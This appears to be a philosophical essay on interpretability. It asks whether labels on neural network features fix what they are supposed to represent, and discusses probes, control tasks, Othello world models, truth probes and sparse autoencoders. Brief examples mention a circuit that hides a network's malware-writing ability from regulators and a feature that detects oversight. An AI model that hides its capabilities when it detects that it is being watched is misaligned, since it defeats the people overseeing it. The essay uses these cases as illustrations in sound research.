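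Features are an easier case for Hattiangadi's side than words. A speaker can decide what to say, but a unit with fixed weights always gives the same response to the same inputs, so there is nobody who could have the obligation. Correctness doesn't guarantee that firing on horses is *good* either, in the sense that it is good for a smoke alarm to sound in a fire. For example, Williams and colleagues describe, for another purpose, a circuit that hides from regulators a network's ability to write malware. If a feature in this circuit represents the presence of regulators, the network will hide its ability better the more often the feature is correct.

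The first premise is therefore true only if it means that a feature can be right or wrong. Some uses of labels don't require even that. In *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond discusses the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers find it useful to describe its gears in terms of the sun and moon, because the relations between these bodies model how the gears affect each other. Richmond says this use doesn't depend on whether the gears *really* represent the sun and moon. An interpreter could likewise call a unit "horse" just to keep track of its role in the network, but would then have no grounds for saying that it misfired on a cow.

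### When several targets fit

Kripke's sceptic would accept the second premise about anything. Cummins' faulty calculator, which might be an adder or a "shmadder", raises much the same doubt. But this doubt also applies to the words in the label, since everyone's past use of "horse" fits a strange meaning that includes cows from next year. If we set the doubt aside for the word "horse", we can set it aside for the horse unit too. The interesting version of the premise is that several *sensible* targets remain after ordinary investigation.

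Ordinary investigation can rule out many candidate targets. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and to pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that on this evidence it might have been a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. But it activated most strongly only when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified the feature and someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". These tests favour the narrower label, but they don't settle whether a weak activation for a similar bridge is a small error or correctly indicates a resemblance.

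Egan thinks that even the best theories of representation leave several candidate contents. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), she examines Shea's treatment of the frog whose neurons respond to small dark moving things. Shea prefers the content "nutritious flying object" because the neurons' correlation with nutritious objects directly explains how they helped frogs to feed. If we cite their correlation with small dark things instead, we have to add that such things are usually nutritious. Egan replies that the two correlations are equally real and that the frog exploits one as much as the other. The first explanation is shorter and clearer, but she thinks the preference for short, clear explanations belongs to the theorist, not the frog. Shea answers that explanatory relations are objective and that other sciences rely on them too.

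Shea is right about that, but it doesn't favour his candidate. Evolution would not have preserved the response if small dark things had not been nutritious, which helps explain why frogs have the neurons. The neurons would not have fired at nutritious things if those things had been large and pale, which helps explain what makes the neurons fire. Both facts are objective, but they support different contents.

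However, the argument needs more than several remaining candidates, because an interpreter doesn't have to choose among them. She can say that the target is partly indeterminate and still identify some errors. Let C be the set of targets that the facts allow. Then

- a firing is an error if it is wrong under every target in C,
- it is correct if it is right under every target in C, and
- otherwise nothing settles whether it is an error.

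Philosophers have used a similar method for vague words such as "bald", though nobody discussed here proposes it for features. Under every candidate target, the frog's response to a fly is correct, and firing caused by an experimenter's electrode when nothing is there is an error. Only cases like the pellet remain unsettled. Similarly, if the only candidates for the invented horse unit are horses and what annotators call horses, its error rate is between 6% and 10%.

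Some indeterminacy about the target makes no difference to what counts as an error. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, recalls W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit is present. The word might mean a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit. Whenever one is present, so is the other, so a detector that reports only presence would make the same errors whichever was its target. Neander also mentions a more troublesome kind of indeterminacy. When someone sees a cow, the causes of the perception include the cow, its hide and the light it reflects. The same pattern of light can occur without a cow, for instance if a hologram produces it, and then the choice of target does affect whether the perception is an error.

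The second premise is therefore plausible for many features, but by itself it supports only the conclusion that their targets are less precise than their labels. Interpreters usually have to choose one short phrase to describe a feature. That is a choice about the label, and the feature may have no target as exact as the phrase suggests.

### Choosing a question and choosing its answer

According to the third premise, choosing among the candidates means deciding what counts as success. Egan's positive account offers the best case for it. She describes a mechanism in early vision that computes how quickly light intensity changes from point to point across an image. In an animal's normal surroundings, sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects. In Egan's view, the computation and this fact about the surroundings together explain how the mechanism helps the animal see. If we add that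 its output "represents an edge", we are giving what she calls a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose. One purpose is to let us sort the mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, since the mechanism has no accuracy conditions without a gloss.

Egan writes about brains, but her account seems easy to extend to artificial networks. The weights would explain how a unit computes its activation, and facts about the pictures would explain why that activation helps to classify them. The label "horse" would then be a gloss on an explanation that was already complete.

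Egan applies this to the frog in a discussion below her précis. A theorist who wants to explain the frog's place in its ecological niche may interpret the neurons' response as meaning "fly". One who wants to explain how the response keeps the frog alive may choose "food", and one who wants to explain how the mechanism works may choose "small dark moving thing". On this account, the content depends on the theorist's aims.

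Neander thinks such cases confuse the concepts a scientist needs to study an animal with the concepts the animal has. Her example is the toad, which has cells that fire when something long and thin moves in the direction of its length, whether it is a worm or a strip of cardboard. Firing at the cardboard is an error if the cells represent food, but correct if they represent worm-like motion. An ecologist studying the toad's niche needs the concept of prey, but in Neander's view the toad need not have it. A biologist can explain how toads get fed by saying that they recognise worm-like motion and that worm-like things are usually edible, without supposing that toads represent anything *as* food.

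So our aims determine which question we ask, but not the answer. The biologist has asked how the toad gets fed, not what its cells represent, so an interest in feeding is no reason to conclude that they represent food. Neander adds that if a toad doesn't represent anything as food, we shouldn't look for an explanation of how it does so. Similarly, wanting to find a deception detector in a network may lead a researcher to search for one, but it doesn't make deception the target of any latent.

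Different questions can also have compatible answers, so an interest in more of the toad's abilities can lengthen our description of what its cells represent without giving us a rival one. Neander notes that the cells help to locate a stimulus as well as to recognise it. We could describe them as representing something worm-like at a certain place, and that representation might be right about what the stimulus is but wrong about where it is. The cells' signals also start the toad turning towards the stimulus, so the signals may also have the content of an instruction.

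Two methods of studying toads might still explain their behaviour equally well while assigning different contents, one "food" and the other "worm-like". Neander says that the content might then really be different relative to each method. It would still be a matter of fact, just as the distance to Vienna depends on where we measure it from but not on anyone's preferences once we have chosen a starting point.

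This removes much of the disagreement about Warsaw. The answer is wrong about where the government is and right about what people write, and both researchers can accept this. They still disagree about which of the two the model was *supposed* to get right. Williams would settle that by asking what training stabilised, which does not depend on whether anyone cares more about capitals or about text.

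The third premise is therefore ambiguous. Anyone who asks how often a feature is wrong has to say what it might be wrong about, and in that sense has to choose a measure of success. But if this only means choosing a question, the choice does not determine the feature's target. To show that it does, a defender of the premise would have to establish that no fact about the network favours any standard for the feature's activations. Selection, learning and the way later layers use a feature may all provide such facts, even if they leave some cases open.

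Egan could object that Neander's distinction assumes there is a further fact about what the toad's cells represent. In her comments on Neander's paper, Egan says she is describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, and that she has no theory of a representation relation that holds independently of their explanations. Neander replies that if Egan's view is only about scientific practice, it is less clear that they disagree about anything substantial.

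A reader of Egan's précis objects that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, since one could describe the same processes in purely chemical terms. He argues that if our purposes select the content, they also select the mechanism, so Egan can't confine them to a gloss. Egan accepts that scientists begin with abilities that they describe in terms of meaning, such as recognising prey, but denies that the explanation must use the same terms. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, also argue that it is hard to treat vehicles as real while treating content as pragmatic. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that to find a vehicle, a researcher has to look for something that correlates with it, but regards these correlations as objective.

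Neander also notes the tension between Cummins' 1975 account of functions and his 1996 account of error. She says the two together look like pragmatism about correctness, though she isn't sure what Cummins would say about this.

### Systems that find their own mistakes

Another realist reply starts from what errors explain. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a stop for a bus to her university, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting won't get her there, so her behaviour looks irrational unless we can say that she wrongly believes the bus is coming. This false belief explains why she waits, and it would do so even if nobody had any interest in her.

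Bielecka and Miłkowski extend the argument to processes inside a person or animal. A system that learns from its mistakes gets better at reaching its goals because its representations become more accurate. They admit that simple feedback does not always involve representation, since a system can adjust itself without being sensitive to what its internal model is about. Their best cases are systems that check a model against several sources of information and revise it when they disagree. In these systems, the standard of correctness has effects of its own, whatever an observer may think of it. (They define a target as a referent, which Cummins does not, but the point doesn't depend on this.)

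How much this helps with artificial networks depends on whether the network corrects its own errors. In ordinary training, the correction comes from outside the network. Once training ends, an image classifier that mistakes a cow for a horse can't detect the error, just as Fodor's frog can keep snapping at pellets without discovering that they aren't flies. The idea would apply better to a network that checks its first answer against other evidence and then revises it. Bielecka and Miłkowski don't discuss these cases.

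*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* also replies to Egan, arguing that an internal state's content is constrained by what the system itself can discriminate and decode, not by what researchers find convenient. For the horse unit, the relevant abilities would be those of the later layers. If they can't distinguish a horse from a statue of one, it is hard to see how the difference could affect what they do. But, as with the frog, a system can have the function of detecting something it can't distinguish from a good imitation, so the later layers' abilities alone can't settle the target.

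### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we calculate what happens in its circuits. From the design stance, we assume that its parts do what they were designed to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational player. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will choose the move that makes most sense.

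The "ought" in this procedure is a standard of rationality. The interpreter has to use it, but she does not have to approve of the computer's goals, and she cannot make her predictions come true by preferring them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no deeper fact about what it believes. Bielecka and Miłkowski count him among those who based representation on rationality but avoided realism about it.

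However, the intentional stance applies mainly to whole systems. In an earlier essay, Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This described well how the program played, even though no part of it contained such an instruction. Similarly, we might predict a language model's answers by saying it believes Warsaw is the capital, without having found any unit or direction to label "Warsaw is the capital".

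Dennett's example of a drinks machine is more relevant to parts. The machine was built in the United States, where it goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. A Panamanian quarter-balboa would put it in the same state, which would be a mistake in the United States. Someone then installs the machine in Panama because it accepts quarter-balboas. The state is now correct when it responds to a quarter-balboa and wrong when it responds to an American quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that no further fact determines what the state *really* means, and that the same is true of states shaped by natural selection.

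If he is right, the machine's structure does not fix its target. But it doesn't follow that describing the machine requires a value judgement. The owner chose the machine for a purpose, and an engineer can ask the owner which coins it is supposed to accept. She can get the answer right even if she thinks selling sugary drinks is a bad idea.

### Norms that the makers set

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives a similar account of whole language models. Ruyant treats them as tools from which people draw conclusions about something else, as they do from maps. Cummins asks what an intender inside a system has the function of representing, whereas Ruyant asks what determines the target of such a tool. Ruyant sorts the answers that philosophers of science have given into three families.

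On content-views, a model represents a target because it resembles that target in a relevant way, such as in structure. On intention-views, users choose the target, and may do so by supposing a resemblance or by interpreting parts of the model as standing for things. On norm-views, the target depends on what it is appropriate to use the model for. The makers, an institution or a settled practice can establish these norms.

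A city map illustrates the differences. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, which is difficult to explain if the map has to resemble the city. Someone who uses it to find their way around Brussels is misusing a map of Lisbon. On an intention-view, this isn't misuse if the map's target is automatically whatever the user wants it to represent. A norm-view allows for both inaccuracy and misuse.

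Ruyant favours norm-views. Ruyant argues against content-views on the grounds that a language model's architecture is largely arbitrary with regard to any plausible target. A model might have 96 layers with 96 attention heads each because those numbers perform well, not because they match anything in the world. Ruyant takes seriously the evidence that some attention heads follow grammatical relations, and that distances between a model's internal vectors match distances in linguists' diagrams of sentences. But the model as a whole mixes grammar with facts, anecdotes and its developers' aims, so it resembles no single thing. Ruyant also rejects intention-views, because users can't say in what respect billions of parameters are supposed to resemble something. Ruyant thinks users who simply interpret the model's outputs as statements about the world are misusing it.

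The positive conclusion is that each language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define. They do this first by filtering the training data, for instance by removing insults and favouring texts that resemble Wikipedia, and then by fine-tuning the model on human ratings. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction about how an appropriate conversation would go.

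Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that language models represent the world directly: tokens can be meaningless fragments of words, the models are trained on texts, and their makers call them language models. None of these reasons is decisive for features inside the model. Although a fragment may stand for nothing in the world, an internal vector that combines several fragments might stand for something. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that texts can connect a model with the world indirectly. On Cummins' account, renaming a variable doesn't change its target, and renaming a language model shouldn't either.

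Ruyant's treatment of false answers also contains a tension. Ruyant says that we shouldn't regard the models' fabrications as a defect, since the models don't represent the world directly, but the constraints that define appropriate texts include factual ones. If developers count only true answers as appropriate, a model that invents a court case has misrepresented the class of appropriate texts because the case doesn't exist.

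Ruyant's view involves values more directly than Egan's does. Developers who decide which texts are appropriate make moral and aesthetic choices as well as linguistic ones, and Ruyant wants people to examine those choices critically. But these are the developers' values, so an interpreter can report that the developers wanted polite answers without caring about politeness. Developers also seldom set norms for hidden units, so a norm-view gives a latent in layer 29 a target only if something connects it to the norms for the whole model.

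### Interests and values

The fourth premise, that deciding what counts as success is a value judgement, is true on a broad reading. People usually investigate what they think is important, and judging something important is a value judgement. An interpreter may look for features connected with deception because she fears that a deceptive model would harm people. Her fear explains why she asked the question, but it doesn't make the answer a value judgement. Similarly, a seismologist may study a fault because a city stands on it, but the magnitude of an earthquake there is not a judgement about the city's worth.

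People with opposite values can share an explanatory interest. A security researcher and a criminal may both want to know whether a certain feature detects regulatory oversight. Only one of them wants the feature to work, but they can use the same experiments and training records and agree on how often it misses. If their values determined the target, they should disagree about what counts as a miss, but they have no reason to.

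The preference for short, clear explanations that Egan finds in Shea's theory is a harder case. Philosophers often call simplicity an epistemic value because it guides our choice of theories. If choosing a content always depends on such a preference, then the choice involves a value in that sense, but so does most of science. A physicist who draws a smooth curve through some measurements prefers a simple law to a complicated one that fits equally well, and few people would conclude that the physicist is judging what is good. The preference also doesn't have to be about success, because it can lead two theorists to describe a feature differently even when they agree about everything the network is supposed to achieve.

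The argument extends to ethical or political values only if they affect which candidate an interpreter selects, not just why she is looking. This could happen if the label expresses approval or disapproval, as "harmful" does, or if she has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. The premises don't show that it happens with a label like "horse".

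## What a probe's label claims

Someone who trains a probe picks its label before looking at the network. The probe also depends on other choices that its accuracy figure doesn't show. Although probing is where one would most expect people's choices to fix a feature's target, these choices mostly settle what the probe is supposed to get right. That may differ from what the network's own feature is supposed to represent.

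### From a list of tags to a claim

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to tell a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They took their labels from a list of 45 tags that puts singular and plural nouns in different categories, though another linguist might have grouped them together. Their examples were about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with the tags already attached.

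They concentrated on ELMo's first layer and compared several kinds of probe. A linear probe scores each tag by a weighted sum of the activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can combine the activations in more complicated ways. On sentences outside the training set, the linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right and an MLP with one hidden layer got 97.3%.

The last choice is how to word the result. Given these figures, a researcher could write that a probe can predict parts of speech from the first layer, that the layer encodes parts of speech, or that ELMo represents them. These claims differ a good deal in strength, though all three are based on the same accuracy.

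The label affects training only through the marks it puts on the examples. If two labels mark every example the same way, the same training run produces the same direction w for both, and no accuracy figure can distinguish them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that, even for a single concept, probes trained on different datasets can find different directions, because the concept may occupy several dimensions and each dataset may bring out a different one.

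### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may also do well because it learns the task itself, even if the network has computed little of the answer. Hewitt and Liang observe that if the activations preserve everything about a sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. To see how much of the 97% came from the probe's own learning, they gave each probe a second task that ELMo could not have learned.

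They went through the vocabulary and assigned each word one of the 45 tags at random. If "dog" drew tag 17, then every occurrence of "dog" had tag 17, whatever the sentence. A probe can only learn these assignments by recognising each word and memorising its number. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

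| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech but made it much worse at memorising. On the task of linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on, an MLP scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on arbitrary ones.

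Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single tag, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, and the task may be too unlike language to make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that can convey the labels to someone who already has the activations,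 since memorised labels need a long message.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that puts the question to the language model in a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it is the least selective method in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggests the opposite. The paper's proposed explanation is that the control task relies on a doubtful assumption, that the representations cannot help with a random task.

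Researchers still use control tasks, but they now tend to adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. It succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control task therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Their average advantage was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

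Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is fair if "encodes" means that the property is easy to decode from the activations, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network itself uses the property.

### Decodability, use and target

When someone labels a direction "noun" on the strength of a probe, they may be making any of these claims:

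- Decodability: an outsider can predict from the activations whether a word is a noun.
- Use: the network's later computations depend on that information.
- Target: the direction is supposed to represent nouns, so its activation is an error if the word is a verb.

A property can be decodable without being used. The lift controller from earlier might keep a count of its journeys for the maintenance company. An engineer could estimate the machine's age from that count, but the motor routine doesn't use it.

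The network can also use a feature for information other than the feature's target. Suppose the later layers of an image classifier use the horse unit's activation as evidence that a photo was taken outdoors, and this helps them recognise tractors. Then "outdoors" can be decoded from the unit and the network uses it. But if the unit fires on a horse in a stable, it has detected a horse correctly, and the error is in the later layers, which treat the photo as an outdoor one.

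*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* ranks claims by strength on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a probe's success. The next covers interventions, or what happens on average when someone changes an activation. The highest covers counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused this particular request if a certain activation had been different. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. If a probe can predict from some layer whether a model will refuse, this shows refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.

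The same paper reports a pilot study of how often interpretability researchers claim more than their evidence supports. The study covers 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the claims it could score, 53.5% used words that can suggest a higher rung than the method reached. In 12.4% the gap was two rungs, for instance when a paper inferred "the model encodes X" from a probe's success. The abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

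A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original ratings, and seven models rated the claims again. Their agreement about the size of the gaps was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the share of claims with a gap to 47%. Many researchers also use "encodes" loosely to mean that something is decodable. The paper warns against treating the result as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable.

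The pilot study places "represents" on the top rung, along with "computes" and "stores", which is a sensible warning to anyone who has only trained a probe. But moving up the ladder does not by itself establish a target. Someone who knew every counterfactual about the horse unit would know that its firing promotes both "horse" and "tractor", but would still need a reason to count firing in an empty field as a mistake and firing in a stable as correct. The paper does not discuss targets in Cummins' sense, so this is a limit on what one can infer from the ladder, not an objection to it.

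### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding tries to make a philosophical notion of representation testable with probes. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could misrepresent the property. She regards these as conditions that different theories of representation can share, not as a complete theory.

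Her test for information is whether someone can train a successful probe, meaning one that does well on inputs outside its training set. This has a simple justification in information theory. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about a property Z before anyone looks at the activations h. The information that h carries about Z is then at least

H(Z) − the probe's average loss

For example, if half the words in a sample are nouns, the uncertainty is one bit per word. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun, and a better probe might reveal more.

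To test whether a system uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that they carry less of that information, and checks whether the system's output gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [...] at us", and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does so by using the information that "man" is singular, then removing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally likely. If the removal only made a different tense more likely, that would not show that BERT uses the information about number.

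Removing only the intended information is hard. The later layers of BERT don't contain the researcher's probe, so nobody knows exactly how they use the activations. Harding therefore requires the change to confuse *every* successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She thinks control tasks help identify these probes, because they show which probes memorise, and the later layers are unlikely to work that way. The change should also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly as they were. Otherwise BERT might fail because the researcher had garbled the grammar of the whole sentence. Harding notes that a popular method, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and erases the direction it finds, can fail both requirements, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property and the erasure may damage information about other properties.

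Misrepresentation gets a similar test. Suppose that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activation vector h to a(h) so that the probes' predictions move closer to the true label. For each plausible probe g, this requires

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

where p is the true distribution over labels and D measures how far a prediction is from it. If "waltzes" is certainly a noun and the probe first gives "noun" a probability of 0.2, the distance is log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces it to about 0.15. If BERT is then more inclined to accept the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word.

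This test can distinguish an error in the activation from an error in later processing, which a probe's accuracy cannot do. For example, BERT might have recognised "waltzes" as a noun and gone wrong later. The activation would then need no correction, and the researcher would have to look elsewhere for the fault. Cummins wanted a theory of representation to separate bad information from bad reasoning in this way, though Harding doesn't build on his account.

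But the test presupposes a target, because the researcher has to supply both the true label and a measure of how good the output is. In Williams' example of the Polish capital, suppose a researcher corrects a model's activations so that it answers "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw". If the measure is truth, the output has improved and the original activation was a misrepresentation, but the output has got worse if the measure is how well the model predicts what people write. A researcher who started with the label "what people call the capital" would find nothing to correct.

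Harding stipulates the task so that she can set aside the question of how a model's states come to be about the world, and she says her conditions do little to make content determinate. If two properties always go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, she thinks there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. Her framework therefore needs a theory of targets from elsewhere, such as Shea's account of what training has stabilised.

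### Black and white, mine and theirs

In an unusually clear case, researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello chose one set of labels and then found a better one. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

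Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3" or "D6", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model had eight layers with 512 units each, and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for every square on which a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers withheld every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

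They then trained probes to read the board from the activations. For each of the 64 squares, a probe predicted whether it was black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%, little better than the 27% or more that the same probes got on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7% in the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had a representation of the board, but that it was nonlinear "in an essential way".

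To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce.

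In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75.0% for their best linear probe with the old ones.

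A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is then black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, αm + βt. Black discs give α + β and −α − β, and white discs give α − β and −α + β. Each pair adds up to zero, so no threshold can have both black values above it and both white values below it. If half the squares were occupied, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues found. They do not give this last calculation, which is inferred from their figures.

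The new labels also made it easier to control the network. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the more complicated method. They also found attention heads that look only at the current player's moves, and others that look only at the opponent's. These results suggest that the network itself uses the distinction between the current player's discs and the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a good reason to expect this, which is that legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. If every disc changed colour and the players swapped sides, the legal moves would stay the same.

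The first choice of labels misled careful researchers about the form of the representation. People who disagree about ethics, politics or whether Othello is worth playing have no reason to disagree about the error rates that corrected this mistake. Nanda and colleagues describe the lesson as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They had to think of the new labels before they could test them, but the test could have failed.

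They also suggest a more relativist lesson, that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". If a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. That seems right about this neuron, but it affects only the choice of description. Both labels count the same activations as errors, such as an activation of 9 when the objects are 4 metres apart.

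A network can be wrong about whose disc it is even though its activations give the right colour. Suppose it treats white as the player to move when it is black's turn. It then marks a black disc as "yours", which is an error if the target is whose disc it is. But "yours" on white's turn means black, so someone who works out the colour from the network's own activations will get the right answer. Whether the network made one mistake or two therefore depends on what its parts are supposed to represent. Its training favours "mine" and "yours", because it was trained to predict legal moves, which depend on ownership and not on colour.

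Both pairs of labels meet the usual practical standard for a representation, so that standard cannot be used to choose between them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a pragmatic view from neuroscience, which counts activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters behaviour as expected. "Black" and "white" pass this test with a nonlinear probe, and "mine" and "yours" pass it with a linear one.

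Lampinen and colleagues also show why it is risky to judge a feature's importance by its prominence. They describe a network that learned to classify inputs perfectly by each of two properties, one simple and one complicated. The output depended on both in the same way, but the simple property accounted for more than half of the variance in the layer before the output, and the complicated one for only about 5%. A researcher who labelled only the most prominent patterns could easily overlook the complicated property.

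*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the Othello result to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and reports up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision. But the network Nanda and colleagues studied doesn't seem to rely on the board alone. They found that towards the end of a game it often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, and suggest it may have a shortcut for nearly full boards. Even a well-supported label may describe only part of how a network gets its answers.

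### "True" and "commonly asserted"

The rules of Othello make it clear what the network has to keep track of. Most text has no such rules, and it is hardest to tell what the network is tracking when the label is something like "true". Some probes predict quite accurately whether a statement is true, but most true statements in an ordinary dataset are also ones that people commonly assert, and most false ones are not.

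Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements, and the labels "true" and "commonly asserted" agree on 950 of them. The other 50 are popular misconceptions and little-known truths. A probe that perfectly tracks what people commonly assert will score 95% as a truth probe. If the researcher leaves out those 50 statements, the probe will score 100%, and training it on "commonly asserted" instead of "true" would have produced exactly the same direction.

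Neither control tasks nor tests of use would expose the problem. The probe isn't memorising words, so its selectivity may be high. The model may well use the information, because information about what people commonly assert is very useful for predicting text. To distinguish the labels, the researcher has to test the probe on statements where they differ.

In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did badly on negated versions of similar statements. The probes had therefore not learned to detect truth in general. The two philosophers later proposed that an internal state should be called a belief only if it is accurate and coherent, works the same way across different subjects, and is used by the model.

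Coherence is especially useful here because a researcher can test it without knowing the facts. A statement and its negation can't both be true, but people can commonly assert both, as they do when they say that opposites attract and also that they don't. If a feature is strongly active for both statements, "commonly asserted" is a better label for it than "true". Levinstein and Herrmann don't make this argument, which applies the standard to the present question.

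Suppose tests show that the feature follows popular opinion even when popular opinion is mistaken. We could say that the feature targets popular opinion and is nearly always right, or that it targets truth and makes an error on every popular misconception. Further probing can't decide between these descriptions, because they imply the same activations. The model's training might help decide, as in the Warsaw case. Truth is a more plausible target if people rewarded the model for answers they had checked than if the model has only learned to predict text.

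## What a sparse autoencoder's label claims

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of, and the first labels for the Othello network show that even a good guess can mislead. Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this problem because they are trained without labels. This raises the hope that the dictionary lists the network's own categories and interpreters only have to name them.

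Interpreters still choose the size of the dictionary, how many latents can be active at once and what text to train on. They later choose which passages to show the labelling model and how to score its description. The training choices affect which latents there are to label and the labelling choices affect how the labels are worded, but none of these choices determines what a latent is supposed to represent.

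### Size and sparsity

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, and would describe a blue square with two of them. A dictionary of nine could have one for every combination, and would need only one latent for the same blue square. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses this example to show how the sparsity penalty encourages latents that represent combinations.

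Suppose the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation vector is their sum. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct this vector perfectly with two separate latents, each with an activation of 1, or with a single "blue square" latent, whose direction must also have length 1, with an activation of √2. If the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the activations, it is 2λ for the two latents and about 1.41λ for the combined one. Training therefore favours the combined latent even if the network processes colour and shape separately.

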